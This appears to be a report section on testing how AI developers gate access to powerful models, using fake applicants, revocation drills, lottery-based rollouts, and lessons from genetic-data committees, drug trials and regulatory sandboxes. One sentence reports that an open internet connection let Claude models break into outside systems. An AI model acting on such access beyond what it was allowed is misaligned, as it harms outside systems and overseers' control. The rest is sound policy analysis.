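The most detailed plan for making release decisions jointly came from Stanford. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) objected to each developer setting its release policy alone and proposed a review board with members from universities, industry and civil society.

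A developer would announce which models were available and what research it considered most important. A researcher who wanted access would submit a two- or three-page proposal describing the study, the kind of access it required and how to limit any harm. At least three board members, one of them from the developer, would review it. The board would then recommend approval, rejection or a delay, and the developer would make the final decision. The wider community would be able to see if the developer ignored the recommendation.

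Liang and colleagues expected general norms to emerge from many decisions about particular researchers, models and forms of access, much as case law develops from individual rulings. They also suggested widening access only when certain conditions were met, such as enough time for analysis and a satisfactory safety result. GPT-2's staged release had no such conditions.

The board would have produced a useful public record of which requests seemed acceptable and why, but it would not necessarily have shown whether the decisions were good. The five-step process ended when the developer released the model to the researcher, with no later check on whether the researcher had leaked it or kept to the stated purpose. The board might therefore have approved many requests without learning which ones it should have refused. According to the proposal, designing the board would itself take experimentation.

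The following year Solaiman credited the proposal with making room for discussion, but still saw no organisation that people would turn to by default. In 2026 the companies and the US government chose who got early access to the most powerful models. Even if the Stanford board had flourished, it would have had no clear role in most of those choices, because it was meant for research access and the proposal excluded releasing products to users. Project Glasswing, for example, gave companies a product to use in their work.

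### The cost of a trial

The developer that runs a trial pays for it, but its rivals can use the lessons. Suppose a trial of a vetting process costs $3 million and would save each of five developers $1 million in avoided mistakes. Together they would gain $2 million after the cost of the trial, but a developer that paid for it alone would lose $2 million, so each would prefer to wait for another to do it.

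Liang and colleagues described a collective-action problem of this kind in 2022, writing that developers generally underinvest in responsible AI because they have strong economic reasons to move quickly. Because developers work separately, they also repeatedly spend resources discovering the same problems. This account of their incentives is plausible, but it does not measure how much testing those incentives prevented.

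High costs only partly explain the developers' behaviour. OpenAI paid for the negotiations over GPT-2 and then gave away a summary of the agreement as a template. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, so it could surely have afforded to send some false applications to its own programme. High costs better explain the lack of trials by universities and non-profits, which do not control the models or the login systems and depend on reviewers with little time. Partnership on AI noted that peer reviewers in AI were already overstretched and seldom paid.

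Developers also want to avoid delay. Partnership on AI described a developer that holds back a system to work on safeguards, only for a competitor to launch a similar one without them. Altman called GPT-5.6's limited preview "bad news", which shows that even a short wait can be unwelcome. This explains why a developer would not want to begin a three-month trial when a new model is ready to sell, but not why it hadn't tested the same arrangements a year earlier on a model that was already public, when the test would not have delayed a release.

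### Secrecy and competition law

A developer that publishes how it detects impostors helps them avoid detection. The US government kept its hacking tests and partner-selection rules secret, and companies have similar reasons to reveal little about their vetting. Even the Partnership on AI checklist, which generally promotes openness, recommends "appropriate transparency" about safeguards while protecting their integrity.

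Secrecy better explains why few tests are published than why few are run. Some developers may regularly try to deceive their own vetting staff without disclosing it. OpenAI found a fault in its own verification process but has not said whether a deliberate test revealed it. If private tests are common, the shortage of testing is smaller than it looks from outside, but each company still has to learn from its own mistakes, and outsiders have to trust its account of the results.

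A developer can publish something useful without giving away its method. For example, it could report that it caught 18 out of 20 false applicants without explaining how.

Competition law might discourage rivals from testing release options together, but there is little evidence that it has prevented tests. If several developers agreed to refuse the same customers or delay their releases, they could face accusations of acting as a cartel, so a cautious company lawyer might object to a joint trial. Partnership on AI listed eight ways poor coordination could cause trouble, from lost professional credit to a rival exploiting a delay, but did not include competition law. The Stanford proposal does not mention it either. The law also would not prevent a company from testing its own programme or paying a university to do so.

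### A task without an owner

The best-supported explanation is that no organisation was responsible for testing release options. The Partnership on AI concentrated on research publications and left products for later, while the Stanford proposal excluded products. Conferences reviewed papers, and government institutes tested models. A trusted-access programme is part product, part research arrangement and part security measure, so each of these bodies could reasonably regard it as another's responsibility.

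A company or maintainer is usually responsible for fixing a software flaw, but Partnership on AI noted that this is often untrue of AI. If a new model makes convincing fake video, the weakness is in human perception, and researchers can't report it to anyone who could fix it. Vetting has the same problem. Anthropic is clearly responsible for fixing a weakness in its own application form, but no one is responsible for finding out whether such forms work at all.

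A task can have no owner because nobody considers it worth doing, so the lack of an owner may itself be partly a result of the poor incentives described above. The large developers had the money and contacts to set up a shared testing body if they had badly wanted one. When the US government took on some of the work in June 2026, it had to improvise.

### Waiting for a dangerous model

Practising how to protect a model can seem pointless when the model is not dangerous. The undated forum post *Staged release* gives a version of this view. Its author, who had seen only one analysis of staged release (a dissertation by Shevlane), doubted that staging mattered much while new models were only slightly better than old ones and had shown no warning signs of dangerous abilities. The author also thought a developer would hardly need staging if it assessed risks well, made its models resistant to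 jailbreaks and monitored their use, but did not think any developer was yet doing all of this very well. The author expected staging to matter more once a small advance could make catastrophic misuse possible.

This is a sensible way to decide which models to restrict, but a poor guide to when to test the restrictions, because people need the results by the time a dangerous model arrives. Institutions often seem to wait anyway, judging by the biosecurity board, which the US government created only after the attacks of 2001. Rehearsing early can also be embarrassing, as it was for OpenAI, which was accused of seeking publicity over GPT-2.

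Much of a release option works the same way however dangerous the model is, so developers can test it on a harmless one. For example, they can check whether their vetting catches false company registrations, and they can time how long it takes to cancel an account on any hosted model. But few people will work hard to steal something they could get elsewhere, so an application form that keeps out casual applicants in a trial may still fail against a foreign intelligence service. Such a trial can therefore give good evidence that access controls are weak, but only limited evidence that they are strong.

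### Can developers learn enough from real programmes?

Developers can reply that they test release options whenever they run a programme, and that no exercise can fully reproduce how recipients with real jobs and deadlines behave. For example, a small trial with people playing defenders would probably not have shown Anthropic that fixing flaws was slower than finding them, because the delay came from overworked maintainers across hundreds of projects.

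This argument is strong for usefulness and convenience. If a form is confusing or a safeguard blocks ordinary work, honest users will complain and the developer can change it. Many of these mistakes are easy to correct when the model is hosted.

It is much weaker for deception and theft. A developer doesn't know whether a real applicant is honest, so it can't count how many dishonest ones it has admitted. If one recipient in 200 is dishonest on average, a programme with 200 recipients has a 63% chance of including at least one, but it may look successful because that recipient has not yet done anything noticeable. If a tester sends in 50 false applicants, the developer knows that it should have rejected all 50, so it can count how many it admitted.

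Serious faults can also stay hidden for months, as did the open internet connection that let Claude models break into outside systems. A rehearsal might have revealed the connection before anyone ran a dangerous model with access to it.

Real programmes do not provide good comparisons either. Anthropic and OpenAI took different approaches to data retention, for example, but they also had different models and customers, and neither published how much misuse it detected. A company that sells access also has a reason to describe its own programme as a success.

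Developers can therefore learn from experience how to improve a hosted service after launch, but it is risky to find out that way whether an untested system for controlling access can be trusted with a dangerous model. The risk is greater if recipients hold the weights. A developer might learn from a leak exactly what was wrong with its vetting, but it could use that knowledge only for its next model.

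## How could a release option be tested in advance?

A developer can test a release option before it has a dangerous model to protect. It can run the full release process on a harmless model, send fake applicants to its vetting staff, and hold timed drills in revoking access. When it releases a powerful model, it can widen access in steps that allow a fair comparison. Each test measures something different, so a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

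### A full trial on a harmless model

For a full trial, the developer picks a model whose capabilities are already publicly available and treats it as if it were dangerous. It takes applications, vets the applicants, signs agreements, hands out logins or weights, monitors use and then withdraws access. The trial shows how long the process takes, what it costs and at which steps honest participants give up. It also shows whether the steps work together. For example, a university's computing department may find that a storage rule that looked sensible is hard to follow.

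Suppose the developer gives the weights to 40 organisations for six months, with a different hidden mark in each copy so it can trace leaks. If two copies leak, the observed rate is 5%, but with so few recipients the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 0.6% to 17%. A trial of this size can reveal that an arrangement leaks often, but it cannot establish that each recipient's risk is as low as 1 in 3,900, the level a programme with 200 recipients would need to keep the chance of any leak to 5%.

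A trial with a harmless model may understate the risk of theft, because few people will try hard to steal it. A prize for obtaining a copy within agreed rules would attract some attempts. The trial may also overstate the risk of carelessness, because recipients who know the model is harmless may not look after it.

### False applicants

A developer can test its vetting by hiring people to apply for access under false pretences, without telling the staff who handle applications. One tester might invent a security firm, another might work at a real firm but hide how they plan to use the model, and a third might borrow an approved colleague's login. The testers need written permission from the developer and from any organisation whose name they use, because forging an identity document can be a crime.

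The developer should also count the legitimate applicants it refuses. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 10 of them are malicious, and the check stops 90% of the malicious applicants but wrongly rejects 5% of the rest. On average, the developer admits one malicious applicant and refuses about 500 legitimate ones. Only nine of the roughly 509 people it refuses are malicious, so a refusal is poor evidence that someone is dangerous.

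The table compares this standard check with a lighter one, a stricter one, and two standard checks in a row.

| Check | Malicious applicants stopped | Honest applicants refused | Malicious applicants admitted, on average | Chance of admitting at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 50% | 1%, about 100 people | 5 | 99.9% |
| Standard | 90% | 5%, about 500 | 1 | 65% |
| Strict | 99% | 20%, about 2,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
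| Two standard checks | 99% | 9.75%, about 970 | 0.1 | 10% |

Moving from the light check to the standard one turns away about 100 more honest applicants for each additional malicious applicant stopped. Moving from the standard check to the strict one turns away about 1,700. The strict check is therefore worth using only if a malicious recipient would do at least 1,700 times as much harm as an honest one would do good. That may be true of a model that can attack power grids, but it isn't true of a model that only improves spam.

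Two standard checks together stop as many malicious applicants as the strict check and refuse half as many honest ones, provided the two checks fail independently. They won't if both rely on the same passport, because a good forgery will pass both.

An average refusal rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group. If 1,000 of the honest applicants come from small or new institutions, and the developer refuses 30% of them but only 2% of the other honest applicants, it still refuses about 5% of honest applicants overall.

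In practice nobody knows which ten applicants are malicious, so testers are useful. The developer needs about 300 independent false applications, all refused, to be 95% confident that the admission rate for such applications is below 1% (by the rule of three, 3/300 = 1%). If one tester gets in, the developer needs about 470 applications in total to support the same claim. A weak check is much easier to expose, because a check that admits 10% of false applicants would let in about 30 of the 300.

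The 300 applications also have to differ from one another. If they all use the same kind of forged company registration, the developer has tested one trick 300 times. The result also applies only to the testers the developer hired, who may be less patient and less skilled than a foreign government's agents.

### Timed drills

A drill tests what happens after vetting has failed. A tester with an approved account starts acting as a thief would, or calls at 2 a.m. on a Sunday to report a stolen key. The developer records when the misuse started, when staff noticed it, when they decided to act and when access ended. Suppose staff took 20 hours to notice, three hours to decide and one hour to end access. Software that cuts off access instantly would save only one of those 24 hours, so the developer should spend the money on detecting misuse sooner.

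One possible benchmark comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research and controls access to a large store of genetic data. According to COGR's *Summary on Updates to NIH GDS Policy* (2024), software developers who work with these data must report an unauthorised release within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, and follow up within three business days. The rule does not penalise slow detection, because the 24 hours begin only when somebody notices the release, but a drill can measure how long detection takes.

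If recipients hold copies, the developer can rehearse a recall by asking them all to delete the model and counting how many reply within a week. A signed statement doesn't prove that a recipient deleted the copy, but if the developer can't reach a recipient at all, the recall has clearly failed for that copy.

Drills are worth holding early because a real emergency leaves no time to work out who should call whom. In April 2026, sellers in China advertised data from UK Biobank, a charity that holds genetic and health information on 500,000 British volunteers. In the Commons debate, a speaker argued that organisations should ideally practise their response to a breach before one happens (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

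Even if staff respond quickly in a drill, a careful attacker might not set off the same alarm. Staff may also be unusually alert if they expect a test that month. Suspending accounts on the slightest suspicion is the fastest way to do well in a drill, so the developer should also count the honest users it suspends.

### A stepwise rollout with a comparison group

The earlier tests provide little evidence about whether restricted access helps defenders. A developer can test this by making the release itself an experiment. Suppose 200 water companies qualify for a restricted model, but the developer can support only 50 new ones every two months. If it draws lots to decide the order, it can check whether the first 50 companies fix more serious flaws, on average, than the 150 similar ones still waiting. Project Glasswing did not include such a comparison.

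A lottery would make some vulnerable companies wait, though the developer could admit the most urgent cases immediately and leave them out of the comparison. The result might also understate the benefit of access, because when a company with access reports a flaw in shared software, the fix also protects companies without access.

The experiment is much less informative about misuse. If a malicious recipient uses the model against a hospital, the harm appears in neither group of water companies. Serious misuse may also be too rare to appear in the first 50.

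The developer should decide before the rollout starts what result would make it stop. For example, it might pause if two or more of the first 50 recipients lose control of a login. If each recipient has a 5% chance of doing so, this rule will halt the rollout 72% of the time. If the chance is only 1%, the rule will still halt it 9% of the time. A stricter rule would stop more bad rollouts, but also interrupt more good ones. OpenAI never set a rule of this kind for GPT-2, and without one a developer with a launch date can explain away almost any bad result. The developer could deposit the rule with an outside body so that nobody can change it later.

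### What committees for genetic data have achieved

Medical researchers have tried gated access for longer than AI developers have. *From the principles of genomic data sharing to the practices* (Shabani, Knoppers and Borry, 2015) describes data access committees, which review requests to use genetic databases and are usually independent of the researchers who collected the data.

NIH has found few violations of its policies for the database dbGaP. By July 2018 it had approved 42,292 requests and identified 38 violations, or about 0.1%, according to NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*. That rate includes only the violations NIH knew about, and some of those were unrelated to the honesty of recipients. In one case from NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018), an institution had submitted data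 from a person who had withdrawn from a study. NIH asked all 49 users who had downloaded the dataset to destroy it, and confirmed that they had.

UK Biobank shows how misleading a low count can be. The charity used to say its procedures included "in-depth vetting of each applicant", backed by a legal agreement and annual reports. But The Guardian found that approved researchers had accidentally posted participants' data online while publishing their computer code. Between July and December 2025, UK Biobank sent about 80 legal requests to have such files removed from the code-sharing site GitHub, according to GeekWeek's *Alarm wokół UK Biobank. Badacze mogli przypadkowo publikować wrażliwe dane zdrowotne*.

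IBTimes UK's *UK Biobank Data Leak* reported that the data advertised for sale in April came from three research institutions that had permission to use them. Officials believed nobody had bought any. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) found that the data had left the charity's cloud platform in breach of its agreement with the researchers. The platform was hosted, but it let people download individual participants' records. An approved tester who tried to download a file of these records would probably have exposed the weakness quickly.

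The breach also affected researchers who had no part in it. UK Biobank banned the individuals and institutions responsible, and the government asked it to pause all further access until it could block such downloads, according to the UK government's *Oral statement to Parliament*. SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* reports that more than 20,000 researchers lost access. *UK Biobank seeks to recall downloads after health data breach* (Moran, 2026) reports that UK Biobank also tried to recall data that legitimate researchers had already downloaded. Some researchers remained barred because they had not deleted their copies.

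UK Biobank planned to reopen in phases from September. According to UK Biobank's *UKB-RAP*, researchers would not be able to download any results at first. Staff would later check a limited number by hand, and an automated system would follow by early 2027. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported in November that the charity would also review the identity, qualifications and data management of researchers and institutions. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre considered the end of downloads the most important change, because the old arrangement was "built on trust".

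This remedy suits genetic data better than AI. A researcher studying heart disease wants averages, which look quite different from a stolen medical record, so a checker can release the averages and block the record. But a security team using a model to find software flaws wants the same list of flaws an attacker would, so a checker would struggle to distinguish the two uses by their output.

### Vetting a researcher once

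Committees can also be slow. Straightforward approval takes two to three months on average and has taken up to six, according to *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data*. The NIH committees are faster, typically replying within several weeks, according to *Genetic variants in recurrent euploid pregnancy loss*. AISI estimated that open-weight models take four to seven months to catch up in cybersecurity, and an approval of two or three months would use up a large part of that time.

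The committees' staffing explains some of the delay. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* reports a survey of committee members in which 71% said that their job description did not explicitly include their committee work. About 57% of the committees received fewer than ten requests a month. At ten a month, a committee would need 30 months to handle 300 false applications, even if nobody else applied. Small programmes may therefore have to pool their tests.

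Researchers who need several datasets often have to apply separately for each. *A FAIR guide for data providers* attributes this to institutions in different countries not coordinating their access standards. One institution could instead vet a researcher once and let others rely on the result, as OpenAI suggested after its GPT-2 negotiations. Some systems already have the technical part of this. *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing* describes how a researcher signs in at one portal and can reach whichever collections the account's privileges allow.

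Dementias Platform UK offers researchers one route to 42 long-running health studies, which saves paperwork, but each study still makes its own decision. Of the 42, 38 accept the platform's standard legal agreement and 28 accept its streamlined application process. *The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal* reports that a study's committee takes a median of 28 days to reply, and an average of 40.

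Vetting each person only once for all collections would be faster, but one mistaken approval would give access to every collection. With AI, approval for one purpose is also weak evidence that someone should be approved for another. A scientist whom several hospitals trust with patient records may not know how to run a hacking model safely.

### Drug trials and sandboxes

Drug companies widen access in stages too. They usually try a new drug on a few dozen people to check for dangerous effects, then on a few hundred patients, and then on hundreds or thousands, with a comparison group. An independent committee can often review results during a trial and stop it under rules the researchers wrote beforehand. Those rules have to account for repeated checks. If researchers check a useless drug's accumulating results five times, each time with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least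 one false positive is about 14%.

Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, so stopping development is a normal result. The staging of trials also improved after failures. In London in 2006, six healthy volunteers became critically ill after researchers gave them an experimental antibody in quick succession. Regulators now advise treating one person and waiting before treating the next. An AI developer could copy this with little effort by admitting one organisation a week before the others.

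The comparison with drug trials is limited because recipients of a model can choose to do harm. A malicious recipient can behave well during a small trial and misuse the model after a wider release. The people harmed by misuse have usually not agreed to the risk, as trial volunteers have. Recipients who are given the model's weights can also post copies online.

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016 and later reported that about 90% of the firms in the first group had moved towards a wider launch. That figure is a better measure of how useful the sandbox was to companies than of how well it protected customers. The British medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs a sandbox for medical AI called the AI Airlock. Its next phase opened in October 2026, according to the MHRA's *Government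 backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that the government has also accepted advice to authorise healthcare AI in stages.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2026. Amendments made in 2026 appear to extend that deadline to 2 August 2027. A company that follows its agreed sandbox plan in good faith avoids administrative fines under the Act but remains liable for damage to others.

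Regulatory sandboxes normally test a product and its maker, not the people who receive the product early. A hospital trying out diagnostic software, for example, has no reason to steal it. A regulator could still use a sandbox to give developers legal protection while they jointly test how they vet early recipients, which might reassure lawyers worried about competition law. But companies might advertise their participation as a safety certificate.

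### Tiers for open weights

*Beyond the Binary* (July 2025) proposes tiers for open-weight models. AI safety institutes would work out risk thresholds and test methods, and developers would prepare a plan for staged release. Most models could stay open. If a model exceeded the thresholds but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it. Others could experiment in a sandbox, a computing environment where they can use the model without access to its weights.

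The proposal cites dbGaP and UK Biobank as models for admitting only trusted users. About nine months later, UK Biobank's data were for sale. This is a serious objection to the download tier, because people may trust a credential that protects them very little. UK Biobank has now moved away from downloads, while the proposal would introduce them for models that have crossed a danger threshold. The objection is weaker against the sandbox tier, although developers would have to pay for the servers and monitoring.

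### Tiers run by regulators

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that public bodies decide who may use which model. Anyone could use models in the learning tier, even anonymously. The research and development tier would require registration and identity checks, which would be stricter for more capable models. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable models, and nobody could publish those models' weights. National AI safety institutes would assign the tiers, and an international standards body would publish common criteria.

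A regulator would judge each system on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its declared use and safety record. The system's tier is the highest that any of these four indicates:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S).

This prevents a developer from calling a hacking model educational to get it into the open tier, but it also lets mistakes add up. If each judgement has a 5% chance of being too strict, and the errors are independent, a model that belongs in the lowest tier has about a 19% chance of being placed in a higher one.

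Large companies could afford to contest such mistakes, but small ones might not be able to. The proposal also lets a regulator place a system provisionally in the next higher tier until its developer supplies enough safety evidence, which favours companies with their own testing teams. Toh and Jain concede that restriction concentrates capability in fewer hands, that weights leak, and that some developers will publish regardless. They present no trial of their tiers, so regulators would be adopting them based on argument alone.

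### Managed access to biological tools

Biological AI tools, which can design proteins or predict how a virus will behave, need outside controls even more than chatbots do. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the models behind them cannot recognize a user's intent or refuse a request.

The most detailed plan is *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. It sorts tools into four risk levels and sets looser conditions for hosted use than for downloads.

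| Risk level | Example | Who can download the full model | Who can use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | General protein or genome model, not validated by experiment | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
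| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens, with new experimental data | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason |

The host would be a tool developer or a shared platform that hosts many tools. At level 2, it might check an institutional email address. At level 3, it might hold a video call and look for publications. At level 4, it could read grant documents and contact a colleague who knows the project.

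Cost is the main obstacle. Small laboratories often lack the staff to check users year after year, and a platform would have to pay for computing, software and support. The checks also tend to favour people at established, well-funded institutions over those at newer ones, particularly in poorer countries. Carter and Butchello therefore want flexible criteria, and one of their interviewees wanted a human to decide. But flexible criteria also make it easier for a persuasive liar to get access. CEPI, an international body that funds vaccine development, is planning managed access to its own AI system and wants clear, objective criteria set in advance, which would make such deception harder but also exclude some unusual applicants.

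*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a scheme modelled on the rules that make banks check their customers. A university or company would vouch for its own researchers, and the host of the tool would decide which institutions to trust. The host would then screen the tool's output and watch for behaviour that does not match the stated research. For example, virus-like proteins would prompt a review if the user had claimed to study mitochondria, but not if the user developed influenza vaccines. A person would have to approve any suspension.

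They argue that hosts can adopt this immediately, without new laws. That is an advantage over waiting for regulators, but approval may not prevent leaks, since the three research institutions behind the UK Biobank leak were also approved.

Feldman and colleagues would also let hosts share lists of banned users, so that a person banned by one host cannot move to another. Sharing would also extend wrongful bans to every host. If each of ten hosts wrongly bans a different 0.1% of honest users, about 1% of honest users would be banned from all ten. A shared list would therefore need an appeals process before hosts began using it.

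*BioTIER (2026)*, a test of when models should refuse biological requests, notes that other fields verify users by their institution but that nobody has systematically done so for AI biosecurity. NTI has called for pilots of managed access. Level 2 tools would suit these pilots because the tools have real applicants and a leak would do limited harm. A platform could begin by sending itself 30 varied false applications. If it refused them all, it could be 95% confident that it would admit fewer than one in ten such applicants. It would also have a count of the honest biologists it had turned away.
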